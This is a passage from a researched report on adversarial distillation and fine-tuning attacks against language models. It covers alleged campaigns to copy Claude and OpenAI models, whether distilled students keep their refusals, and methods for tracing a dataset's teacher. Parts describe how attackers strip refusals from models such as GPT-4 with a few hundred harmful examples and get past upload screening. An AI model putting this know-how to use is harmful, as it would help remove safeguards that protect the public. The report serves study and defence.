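In the fine-tuning attack, the injured company owns the model being trained, while in extraction it owns the model that supplies the answers. When Zhan and colleagues attacked GPT-4, they trained OpenAI's model on answers from a modified Llama model. An extraction campaign against GPT-4 would instead collect GPT-4's answers to train another model. Limits on queries to commercial models therefore don't stop a fine-tuning attacker who privately runs the model that supplies the answers, and inspecting the datasets that customers upload for fine-tuning doesn't stop a laboratory that trains its own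 model on collected answers. One project could involve both attacks if someone collected harmful answers from a capable proprietary model.

### Whether imitation transfers capability

Early evidence suggested that imitation transferred little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover heavily. More imitation data did not fix this, but a larger base model helped. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions similar to those in one factual benchmark did improve scores on that benchmark.

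The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the crowd workers mistook for accuracy. They had also learned some of its safety behaviour. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers made their output less toxic on a standard test, because they learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. In 2023, a student model could acquire a teacher's manner of responding, including its caution, more easily than its knowledge. The oracle attack depends on the same asymmetry, but the manner the student acquires is the teacher's willingness to comply with harmful requests.

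Reasoning models have made capability easier to transfer. These models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts that in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate about 800,000 worked solutions and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then used supervised fine-tuning alone to train six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these solutions. DeepSeek's report on R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after training on R1's solutions, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

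This result is compatible with the 2023 one. Gudibande and colleagues mostly used final answers to a broad mix of user questions, while DeepSeek supplied step-by-step solutions to problems whose answers it could check. The base models had also improved, so the solutions may have taught them to use knowledge they already had. DeepSeek also worked at a much larger scale than the oracle attack, using more than 2,000 times as many examples as the 340 that Zhan and colleagues used to remove most of GPT-4's refusals.

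A student model's improvement doesn't always come from a stronger teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for financial reasoning. A version trained on its own outputs scored the same as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. Their company, CTGT, promotes its finance models in the article, so it has an interest in showing that expensive teachers are unnecessary. Still, the comparison shows why a distillation study needs a self-trained control. Without one, researchers may credit the teacher with gains that come from more practice on similar problems.

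Distillation from a safety-trained model can also aid misuse. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of a capability gap in a hazardous domain.

### Exact reasoning compared with summaries

Companies now hide the full reasoning of their strongest models and show users a summary. If exact reasoning traces make much better training data than summaries, hiding them limits what a distiller can copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal test of this for cyber capability.

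The researchers tested how much additional cyber capability a teacher's exact reasoning traces would transfer to a student model. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools, which are what users normally see. In the comparison, the student had access to the exact traces. The teacher's work covered coding and defensive cybersecurity. Each student went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

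After the first stage, students trained on exact reasoning generally did better, but accounts of the second stage differ. O'Shei's blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports the advantage after both stages without any condition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the advantage persisted when the student could use more computation to answer. The most specific account, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, reports that the exact-reasoning student stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better at smaller amounts.

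The second and third accounts are compatible. Together they suggest that, after further training, the advantage remained only at the top computation budget and reversed below it. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at length. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) note in *Compress-Distill* that long traces teach students to produce verbose outputs that take a lot of computation. A student with that habit would do poorly on a small computation budget and better on a large one.

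OpenAI nevertheless concluded that protecting exact reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable for attackers with large budgets, who are also likely to be the most dangerous. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the reasoning hidden, and the experiment measured only what exact traces add over a baseline student that was itself distilled from material any paying customer can get. A small difference between the two students could mean that exact traces are of little use, or that the visible material already transfers most of what a student can learn.

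O'Shei, who finds the restrictions excessive, argues that customers need to see a model's reasoning because the first sign that an automated process is going wrong often appears there. Hiding the reasoning from distillers also keeps it from people who supervise AI agents.

### The reported campaigns

The companies' accusations rest mostly on their own account records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. At the end of September, OpenAI reported the July campaign against its models.

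| Accuser and date | Accused | Claimed activity | Claimed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use by agents |
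| Anthropic, June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | Software engineering, reasoning by agents, long tasks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A core cluster linked to Moonshot AI | 16,000 requests over two days | Hidden reasoning |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a campaign contributed to a model. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but some of its requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a student model can benefit from Claude's judgement without copying its prose. MiniMax accounts for most of the total. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

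Anthropic says it attributed each February campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. This could be strong evidence about who sent the requests, though outsiders would need the account records to check it. It is weaker evidence about what the laboratories did with the answers, since a provider cannot observe another company's training runs. Account records can also omit some activity, because a developer can buy logs of other people's conversations without opening an account.

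Anthropic described the Alibaba campaign as the largest known distillation attack against it. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* states that Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg reported the letter.

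OpenAI's July figures come with more qualifications. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made the 16,000 requests. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had fully disrupted it by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the requests were attempts that did not necessarily succeed. OpenAI did not disclose the success rate, the models targeted or the number of users linked to Moonshot.

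In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The July campaign peaked more than a week later, so data from the peak could have helped train a later model but not that version. Earlier campaigns remain a possible source, since Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February. In September, Anthropic also said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days.

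Outside researchers have looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes how researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organisations compared models using 90 questions. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to the Claude model, which makes it less likely that Kimi K3's results reflect habits shared by reasoning models. But the researchers said their work could not establish that distillation caused the similarity, and similar text could have reached Moonshot's training data indirectly.

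There is also public evidence that Chinese developers train on the output of US models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models. This published work shows that the practice is common, but it does not confirm the covert campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI allege.

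When US officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

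By the autumn, both US companies were claiming success against the campaigns. On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. That drop applies to hidden reasoning, so ordinary answers may remain easier to collect.

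OpenAI reported a similar improvement in an internal test in November. Automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI was still acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

The companies present lost safeguards as the main safety risk of adversarial distillation. In its February post, Anthropic first states that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, then that they are unlikely to retain them. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, warning that distillation can copy core capabilities without necessarily copying the safety measures. Anthropic's post describes no test of a distilled model's safety. The claim is easier to judge if we separate the safeguards that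 surround a model from those trained into it.

A provider's filters, account checks and monitoring run on its own systems, so training on the model's answers cannot copy them. For a harmful request, the two kinds of safeguard combine as

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{request gets through}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{request gets through})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's filters and account checks let 5% of harmful requests through and the model complies with 10% of those. The service then answers 0.5% of all harmful requests. A student model that copied the refusals perfectly but ran without these safeguards would answer about 10%, or 20 times as many, assuming the blocked requests were no easier or harder to refuse than the rest. The student can therefore be much easier to misuse than the original service even when it refuses just as well as the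 original model. Its developer could add filters, but anyone who ran an open-weight version could leave them out.

The second factor, the model's own refusals, depends on the training data. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, so the answers they collected probably contained few refusals. A distiller can also select the behaviour it wants. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek had Claude suggest politically safe alternatives to sensitive queries to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek chose this behaviour separately from the skills it was copying.

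Some caution may pass to a student without any refusals in the data, as Tang and Yen found with harm avoidance and correct science answers. CTGT's study found the opposite with censorship. Yu and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher, on 76 pairs of questions, each matching a question sensitive in China with a comparable control. The teacher was about 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions than on the controls. Students trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the original gpt-oss model, even though their financial reasoning improved.

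The students came from a different model family and learned a narrow subject, and both differences probably make transfer less likely. Refusals, like censorship, appear only on certain requests, so a student trained on coding answers might similarly fail to learn its teacher's refusals. That would support the companies' claim for campaigns that collected mainly technical answers, though nobody has shown that refusals and political censorship transfer alike.

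Comparisons of distilled models with ordinary ones give mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with instruction-tuned baselines on several measures of trustworthiness.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output, benign prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxic output, prompts that ask for non-toxic text | 13.46% | 13.77% |
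| Stereotyped output, benign prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Accuracy on moral judgements, benign prompts | 59.14% | 52.49% |

Toxicity hardly changed, but the rate of stereotyped output more than doubled. The distilled models did better on privacy. A single safety score would hide these differences, and none of the rows measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The comparison also cannot show whether a bad result came from the teacher's answers or from the loss of earlier training during fine-tuning.

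Even deliberate attempts to distil safety don't transfer all of it. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason about safety before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a safety gap between teachers and students trained this way, and the gap was not strictly proportional to the teacher's capability. The paper traced some of the unsafe answers to habits of the student's base model. Generating several answers and filtering out those that reflected these habits improved safety on three benchmarks, so the students had learned more about safety than their usual answers showed.

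In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to transfer refusals across languages by training three chat models on a teacher's safe responses. All three lost some mathematical ability, and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, became more successful. When the researchers removed borderline refusals from the data and trained again, the jailbreak success rate still rose by 6.98% for a small Gemma model, but fell by 1.71% for a Qwen model and 6.67% for a Llama model. They call this second experiment preliminary, but it suggests that the choice of examples can determine whether distillation weakens or strengthens refusals.

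Safety data from another model can also make a model safer after distillation. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers took a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions and trained it on safety data from Qwen3-8B. Its safety improved by 25.3%, but its reasoning got worse. A developer that distils a frontier model can therefore choose to add refusals afterwards, with some loss of skill.

A distilled model's refusals may be shallower than its teacher's. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), whether a Llama model distilled from R1 refused depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision to refuse developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that a student that imitates traces may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. They present this as one factor, because the two models also differ in their base models and other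 training.

Independent tests of the accused companies' own models have the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2025, NIST's AI centre reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but it doesn't show why. DeepSeek may have done less safety training, or a different kind, and the models also had different base models and designs. The test also predates the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026, although OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of distillation since January 2025. NIST's later results on Kimi K3 concern its ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they don't help with this question either.

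To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train two copies of one base model, one on a frontier model's answers and the other on comparable answers from elsewhere, and give both the same safety training afterwards. They would then compare both copies with the frontier model running without its filters. The accused companies could do the training on their own models, but the comparison would need the frontier developer's cooperation.

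## Tracing where a fine-tuning dataset came from

Anyone who finds a suspicious fine-tuning dataset can ask whether its content is harmful, which model wrote it, and whether a particular model has trained on it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A safety laboratory may have collected a dataset of harmful answers, a compromised teacher model may have written a dataset of harmless ones, and possibly no model has trained on either dataset.

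| Question | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content harmful? | The text, graded by people or a classifier | Graders disagree, and harmful text can have a legitimate use |
| Which model wrote it? | A watermark, writing style, or records of how someone collected it | Many models add no watermark, and records can be missing or false |
| Did a given model train on it? | The model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to text | The investigator needs access to the model and usually a list of suspects |

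### Harmful answers in safety research

A reviewer can find harmful content by reading a dataset, but can't tell from the text why someone collected it. Safety researchers need harmful answers to train moderation tools and to show models which replies to avoid. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released *BeaverTails*, a widely available dataset, for these purposes.

To build their dataset, Ji and colleagues took about 7,700 provocative questions that people had written for earlier red-teaming and had the language model Alpaca-7B answer each one several times. Annotators then checked every question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled 57.32% of the 30,207 pairs unsafe. They judged each pair as a whole, so a dangerous question counted as safe if the answer defused the risk.

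A larger version has 99,734 distinct pairs, with 3.34 labels each on average, and 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe". The annotators agreed on this label 81.68% of the time. If that figure is the rate at which two annotators gave the same label, it can be compared with the agreement expected from chance:

$$p_e = 0.5536^2 + 0.4464^2 \approx 0.506, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.8168 - 0.506}{1 - 0.506} \approx 0.63$$

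Here $p_e$ is how often two annotators would agree if they labelled at random in these proportions, and $\kappa$ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A value of 0.63 is respectable, but reasonable people still disagree on many pairs.

The researchers used the smaller dataset to train a moderation model and to make Alpaca-7B itself safer. An attacker could fine-tune a target model on the unsafe answers from the same files. A company that found BeaverTails text in a customer's upload would know what the text contained and could look up which model wrote it, but would still have to work out what the customer wanted it for.

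A compromised teacher model can influence a model trained on its harmless answers, even if those answers are completely rewritten first. Knowing which model wrote the answers therefore matters more than anything a reviewer could find by reading them.

### Watermarks in model-written text

A statistical watermark is a pattern that a model's operator adds to the model's text as the model writes. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies a common scheme in which a program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to choose a list of tokens, for example a quarter of the vocabulary. The program then makes these tokens slightly more probable as the next token. The list changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can reconstruct each list and count how many tokens in a text were on the list for their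 step.

If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is marked at each step, unmarked text of $N$ tokens should contain about $\gamma N$ marked tokens by chance. The test measures how far the actual count, $G$, exceeds that number:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose 2,700 of 10,000 tokens are on their lists and $\gamma$ is 25%. Chance alone would give about 2,500, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 43.3$, so $z = 200/43.3 \approx 4.6$. Unmarked text would produce a count this high about twice in a million tries. For a 1,000-token text with the same share, $z$ would be only about 1.5, which unmarked text would reach about 7% of the time. A small bias is therefore much easier to detect in a large dataset than in a single answer.

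The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but repeated phrases break this assumption because the same token after the same context always gets the same result. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of context and token only once.

Watermarks help only if the source adds them. A company can watermark everything its hosted models write, and the watermark could later show that a dataset came from its service. An attacker who runs an oracle privately has no reason to watermark its answers, so a missing watermark is almost no evidence of whether an oracle wrote the text.

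### Traces in a model trained on marked text

Sander and colleagues found that a watermark can also reveal what a model was trained on. A student model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the marked tokens. They call such text radioactive because it contaminates the model.

The watermark leaves only a faint trace in the student. The list of marked tokens depends on the tokens just before it, so the student learns to prefer a marked token only in contexts that appeared in its training data. The ordinary watermark test, run on the student's answers, mostly covers contexts where it hasn't learned this preference. The researchers instead fed marked text through the student and checked which token it predicted at each point. This recreates the right contexts but requires access to the model's predictions. For a student that returns only text, they prompted it for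 new answers and scored only the tokens that followed sequences common in the marked text.

In the main experiment, a chat version of Llama 2 wrote 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When only 5% of the training text was marked, the test on the open model gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$. A model that had never seen the marked text would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

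The test was much stronger when the provider had kept the marked text it generated for a suspect. When 5% of the student's training data was marked, the typical p-value was about $10^{-6}$ if the student had trained on 0.1% of the retained text, $10^{-16}$ if it had trained on 5%, and below $10^{-30}$ if it had trained on 10%. Without a watermark, the comparison method worked only if the investigator had open access to the student and also had the text it was trained on.

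*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. It simulated a thief stealing such a model and distilling it into an ordinary "student" model. The watermark passed to both students, and the test flagged 79.2% of texts from one and 81.1% from the other. It also flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students whose teachers had no watermark, slightly above the intended false-positive rate of 1%. One flagged text would therefore be weak evidence, but chance would be a very poor explanation for about 80 flagged texts out of 100.

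A watermark built into an open-weight model might, in principle, identify an oracle made from that model. The watermark would have to survive the removal of the model's refusals, and the distillation result does not show whether it would.

### Identifying a student's teacher

Without a watermark, investigators can look for stylistic habits that a student model picked up from its teacher. This approach starts from a trained model and a list of suspected teachers, so it reveals the source of a dataset only indirectly.

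Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 student models, each on answers from one of five teacher models in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Students' texts did not reliably resemble those of their own teachers more than those of others, and a teacher did not always assign a high probability to its own student's writing. Grammatical patterns were more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns. The classifier identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing.

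The classifier has to choose one of the five teachers, so it would always match a student of a sixth model with the wrong one. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often the method would name the wrong source when the teacher could be any model.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation. For text from each candidate teacher, their method, DistillDetect, computes

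$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

where $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on that text. The teacher with the highest score is the one whose writing has become most predictable to the student since the earlier version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on teacher A's text fell from 2.0 to 1.4 and the loss on teacher B's from 1.2 to 1.1. The student still predicts B's text better, but A has the higher score, 0.6 against 0.1, and is the likelier teacher. Without the earlier version for comparison, raw probabilities picked out the right teacher for only two of 19 students.

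With the comparison, DistillDetect identified the teacher of all 19 student models from four candidates. In a separate test with ten candidates, it identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven public models. In one experiment, the signal appeared after the student had trained on 32 examples, fewer than the 100 or 340 used in the two studies that introduced the oracle attack. An oracle might therefore leave a measurable trace even in a lightly fine-tuned target.

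Those tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list. In case it wasn't, Rawat and colleagues named a teacher only if it beat the runner-up by a set margin on two separate collections of prompts. They then removed the true teacher from the list, so that any teacher they named would be wrong.

| Setting for the 19 students | Result |
|---|---|
| True teacher on the list | 13 detected |
| True teacher removed, margin set using other students of the same teachers | 0 false accusations |
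| True teacher removed, margin set without any student of that teacher | 5 false accusations |

Five out of 19 is 26%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 49%. Even zero out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The last row would be the closest match for a case with an unfamiliar oracle, because investigators would have no known students of that oracle to set the margin with.

The six students that DistillDetect missed were among the seven taught by Llama 3.3, the only one of the three teachers that does not write out its reasoning. The oracles in the 2023 attacks did not write out reasoning either, so this result is probably the best available guide to how well the method would detect their students. For DeepSeek-R1's students, accuracy fell to zero when the investigators could see R1's final answers but not its reasoning, which would make the method hard for outsiders to use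 when a teacher's reasoning is hidden.

Later training can make the comparison harder still, because the version from before distillation may no longer be available. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, built a method called SCOUT that needs only the current answers of the student and the suspects. Like Wadhwa and colleagues' method, it counts grammatical patterns, but it corrects for the fact that some models write in a more typical style than others:

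$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\right]$$

For prompt $i$, $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the student's answer and candidate $T$'s usual style, and $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that style. $N$ is the number of prompts, and $\sigma(T)$ measures how much the other candidates' distances vary. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose a student's distance from A is 0.30, and the other candidates' distances from A average 0.32 with a spread of 0.04. The student's score for A is then −0.5. If its distance from B is 0.35, and the others average 0.45 with a spread of 0.05, its score for B is −2. SCOUT therefore picks B, even though the student's distance from A is smaller.

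Jang and colleagues tested it on 12 public models that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained further by other groups. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two collections of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
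| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, with the version from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, with a version from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The conversation columns matter more for the oracle attack because its training data consists of answers to requests. R1's influence seems easy to recognise in mathematics, where even general-purpose language models acting as judges identified it for at least 11 of the 12 models. On conversation prompts, those judges identified it for at most one. SCOUT's advantage on conversation prompts is impressive, but all 12 models had the same teacher and descended from two base models of the same family. SCOUT also correctly cleared those two base models, but two are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

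Another approach traces individual sentences. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that different models assigned to parts of a student model's reasoning, and could identify the true teacher "to some extent".

Neither Wadhwa's group nor Rawat's included a model with its refusals removed among the candidates, and Jang's group tested SCOUT on students of R1. So there is no direct evidence that these methods can identify an oracle. They might identify the family it came from, but telling a modified model from its original would be harder, because removing refusals is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour, including its style, unchanged. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases, or models linked by distillation, may produce text too similar for an exact match. They also point out that when SCOUT doesn't identify a teacher, that doesn't rule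 out the candidates.

### How many possible oracles there are

There are so many uncensored models that it is hard to list the ones that could have produced a given dataset. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on a large public hub. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers the same hub from January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates original models from copies. A language model classified 12,360 of 17,727 candidate entries as connected with removing safeguards.

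| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

The two surveys covered different periods and used different definitions, so their similar totals don't show that growth has stopped. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before November 2025 and about 338 per month over the next four and a half months, after a new tool had automated much of the work.

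The similarity of the candidate models is a bigger obstacle than their number. Rawat and colleagues correct for the number of candidates by multiplying the p-value by one less than that number. With 3,471 candidates, a p-value would have to be below about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to pass the usual 5% threshold, and many of their p-values were far lower. But most of these models derive from a few open-weight families, and compressed copies of one model should answer almost identically. An investigation could identify a family but be unable to distinguish among hundreds of its members.

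Finding the model that generated a dataset would not necessarily identify the attacker, because anyone can download the model. Deleting the original model would not remove the oracle, because other accounts hold compressed copies. An attacker who uses one of the 178 datasets in the survey may also never have run an oracle.

### Resold conversation logs

Records of who collected a dataset, and from which model, could make much of this investigation unnecessary. They are useful only if someone can account for the data at every step from the model to the final file, and reselling conversation logs breaks this chain of custody.

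Qian (2026), writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes unofficial services in China that resell access to American models, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. The reseller's server forwards each customer's request to the AI company and passes back the answer, and the reseller can keep a copy of both. Logs of programming work may include long exchanges in which a person has checked the model's output, which makes them valuable as training data.

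Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit by selling these logs. Qian says the claim that resellers systematically sell them is unverified, but notes that several datasets of Claude's reasoning are on a public hub with no clear origin. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) states more firmly that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts.

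Even an honest buyer may not know which model wrote a log, because the reseller controls where each request goes and can substitute a cheaper model under the expensive one's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them. The audit found widespread differences from the official services and evidence that some misstated which model was answering. In one comparison that Qian cites, a service that claimed to offer Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical benchmark, against 83.82% for the official version.

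A false label matters for safety as well as quality. A developer might pay for answers from a carefully trained commercial model and receive answers from a model with weaker safeguards or none. If the student model later refused fewer harmful requests, the developer's records would list the wrong teacher.

The account records that Anthropic and other AI companies rely on have a similar gap, because they may identify only a reseller with thousands of customers. The people who wrote the requests may not know about the training either. Anthropic has alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on its replies, according to a September 2026 news report carried by WDEZ, a US radio station. Some of those conversations included sensitive information. Only the laboratory that collected such a dataset would have a full record of the customers' questions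 and Claude's answers.

### Documentation and disclosure law

Documentation is meant to record where a dataset came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration, has traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites often omit or misstate the licence. Its work is voluntary and not binding. It can help a developer trace a public dataset, but not an investigator with an unlabelled private file.

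The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for that summary, issued in July 2025, includes a section on synthetic data where providers name the models on the market that they used to generate training data. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. It seldom applies to people who only fine-tune, because under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few hundred answers takes a tiny fraction of that.

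California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024 and effective 1 January 2026, requires developers who make generative AI available to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data. They must include the sources or owners of the datasets and disclose whether they used synthetic data in development. The law does not expressly require them to name the model that generated the synthetic data. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification under the law, so it could apply to someone who publicly releases a fine-tuned model.

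Both laws rely on developers to describe their own data accurately. They may help an honest company avoid a dataset of doubtful origin, but neither requires an attacker who fine-tunes a model for private use to publish anything.

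## Tests of defences

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can defend them at every stage, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has to build in any protection before release. *TamperBench* notes that such built-in protection can also help fine-tuning services, which can combine it with their other defences.

### What a fine-tuning service can do

A fine-tuning service may use a classifier to screen uploaded training data, including answers from an uncensored model, and then remove the examples it flags as harmful or reject the whole dataset. Zhan and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-4 after OpenAI had added filtering. The service blocked some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder, but the researchers' own training examples still passed. They give no detection rate, and OpenAI may have changed its screening since.

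How much a screen helps depends partly on what the service does with the examples it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screen recognises 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the service deletes only the flagged examples, 34 of the 340 in the GPT-4 attack remain, and about 30 were nearly enough in the follow-up test. If the service rejects any dataset that contains a flagged example, the same screen stops the attack almost every time. But it also turns away honest customers, because a harmless dataset of 10,000 examples would contain about ten flagged ones.

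Attackers can also evade screening, because even a perfect detector of harmful text would pass a compromised teacher's harmless answers. Checking where the data came from would help only if the company already suspected a particular teacher.

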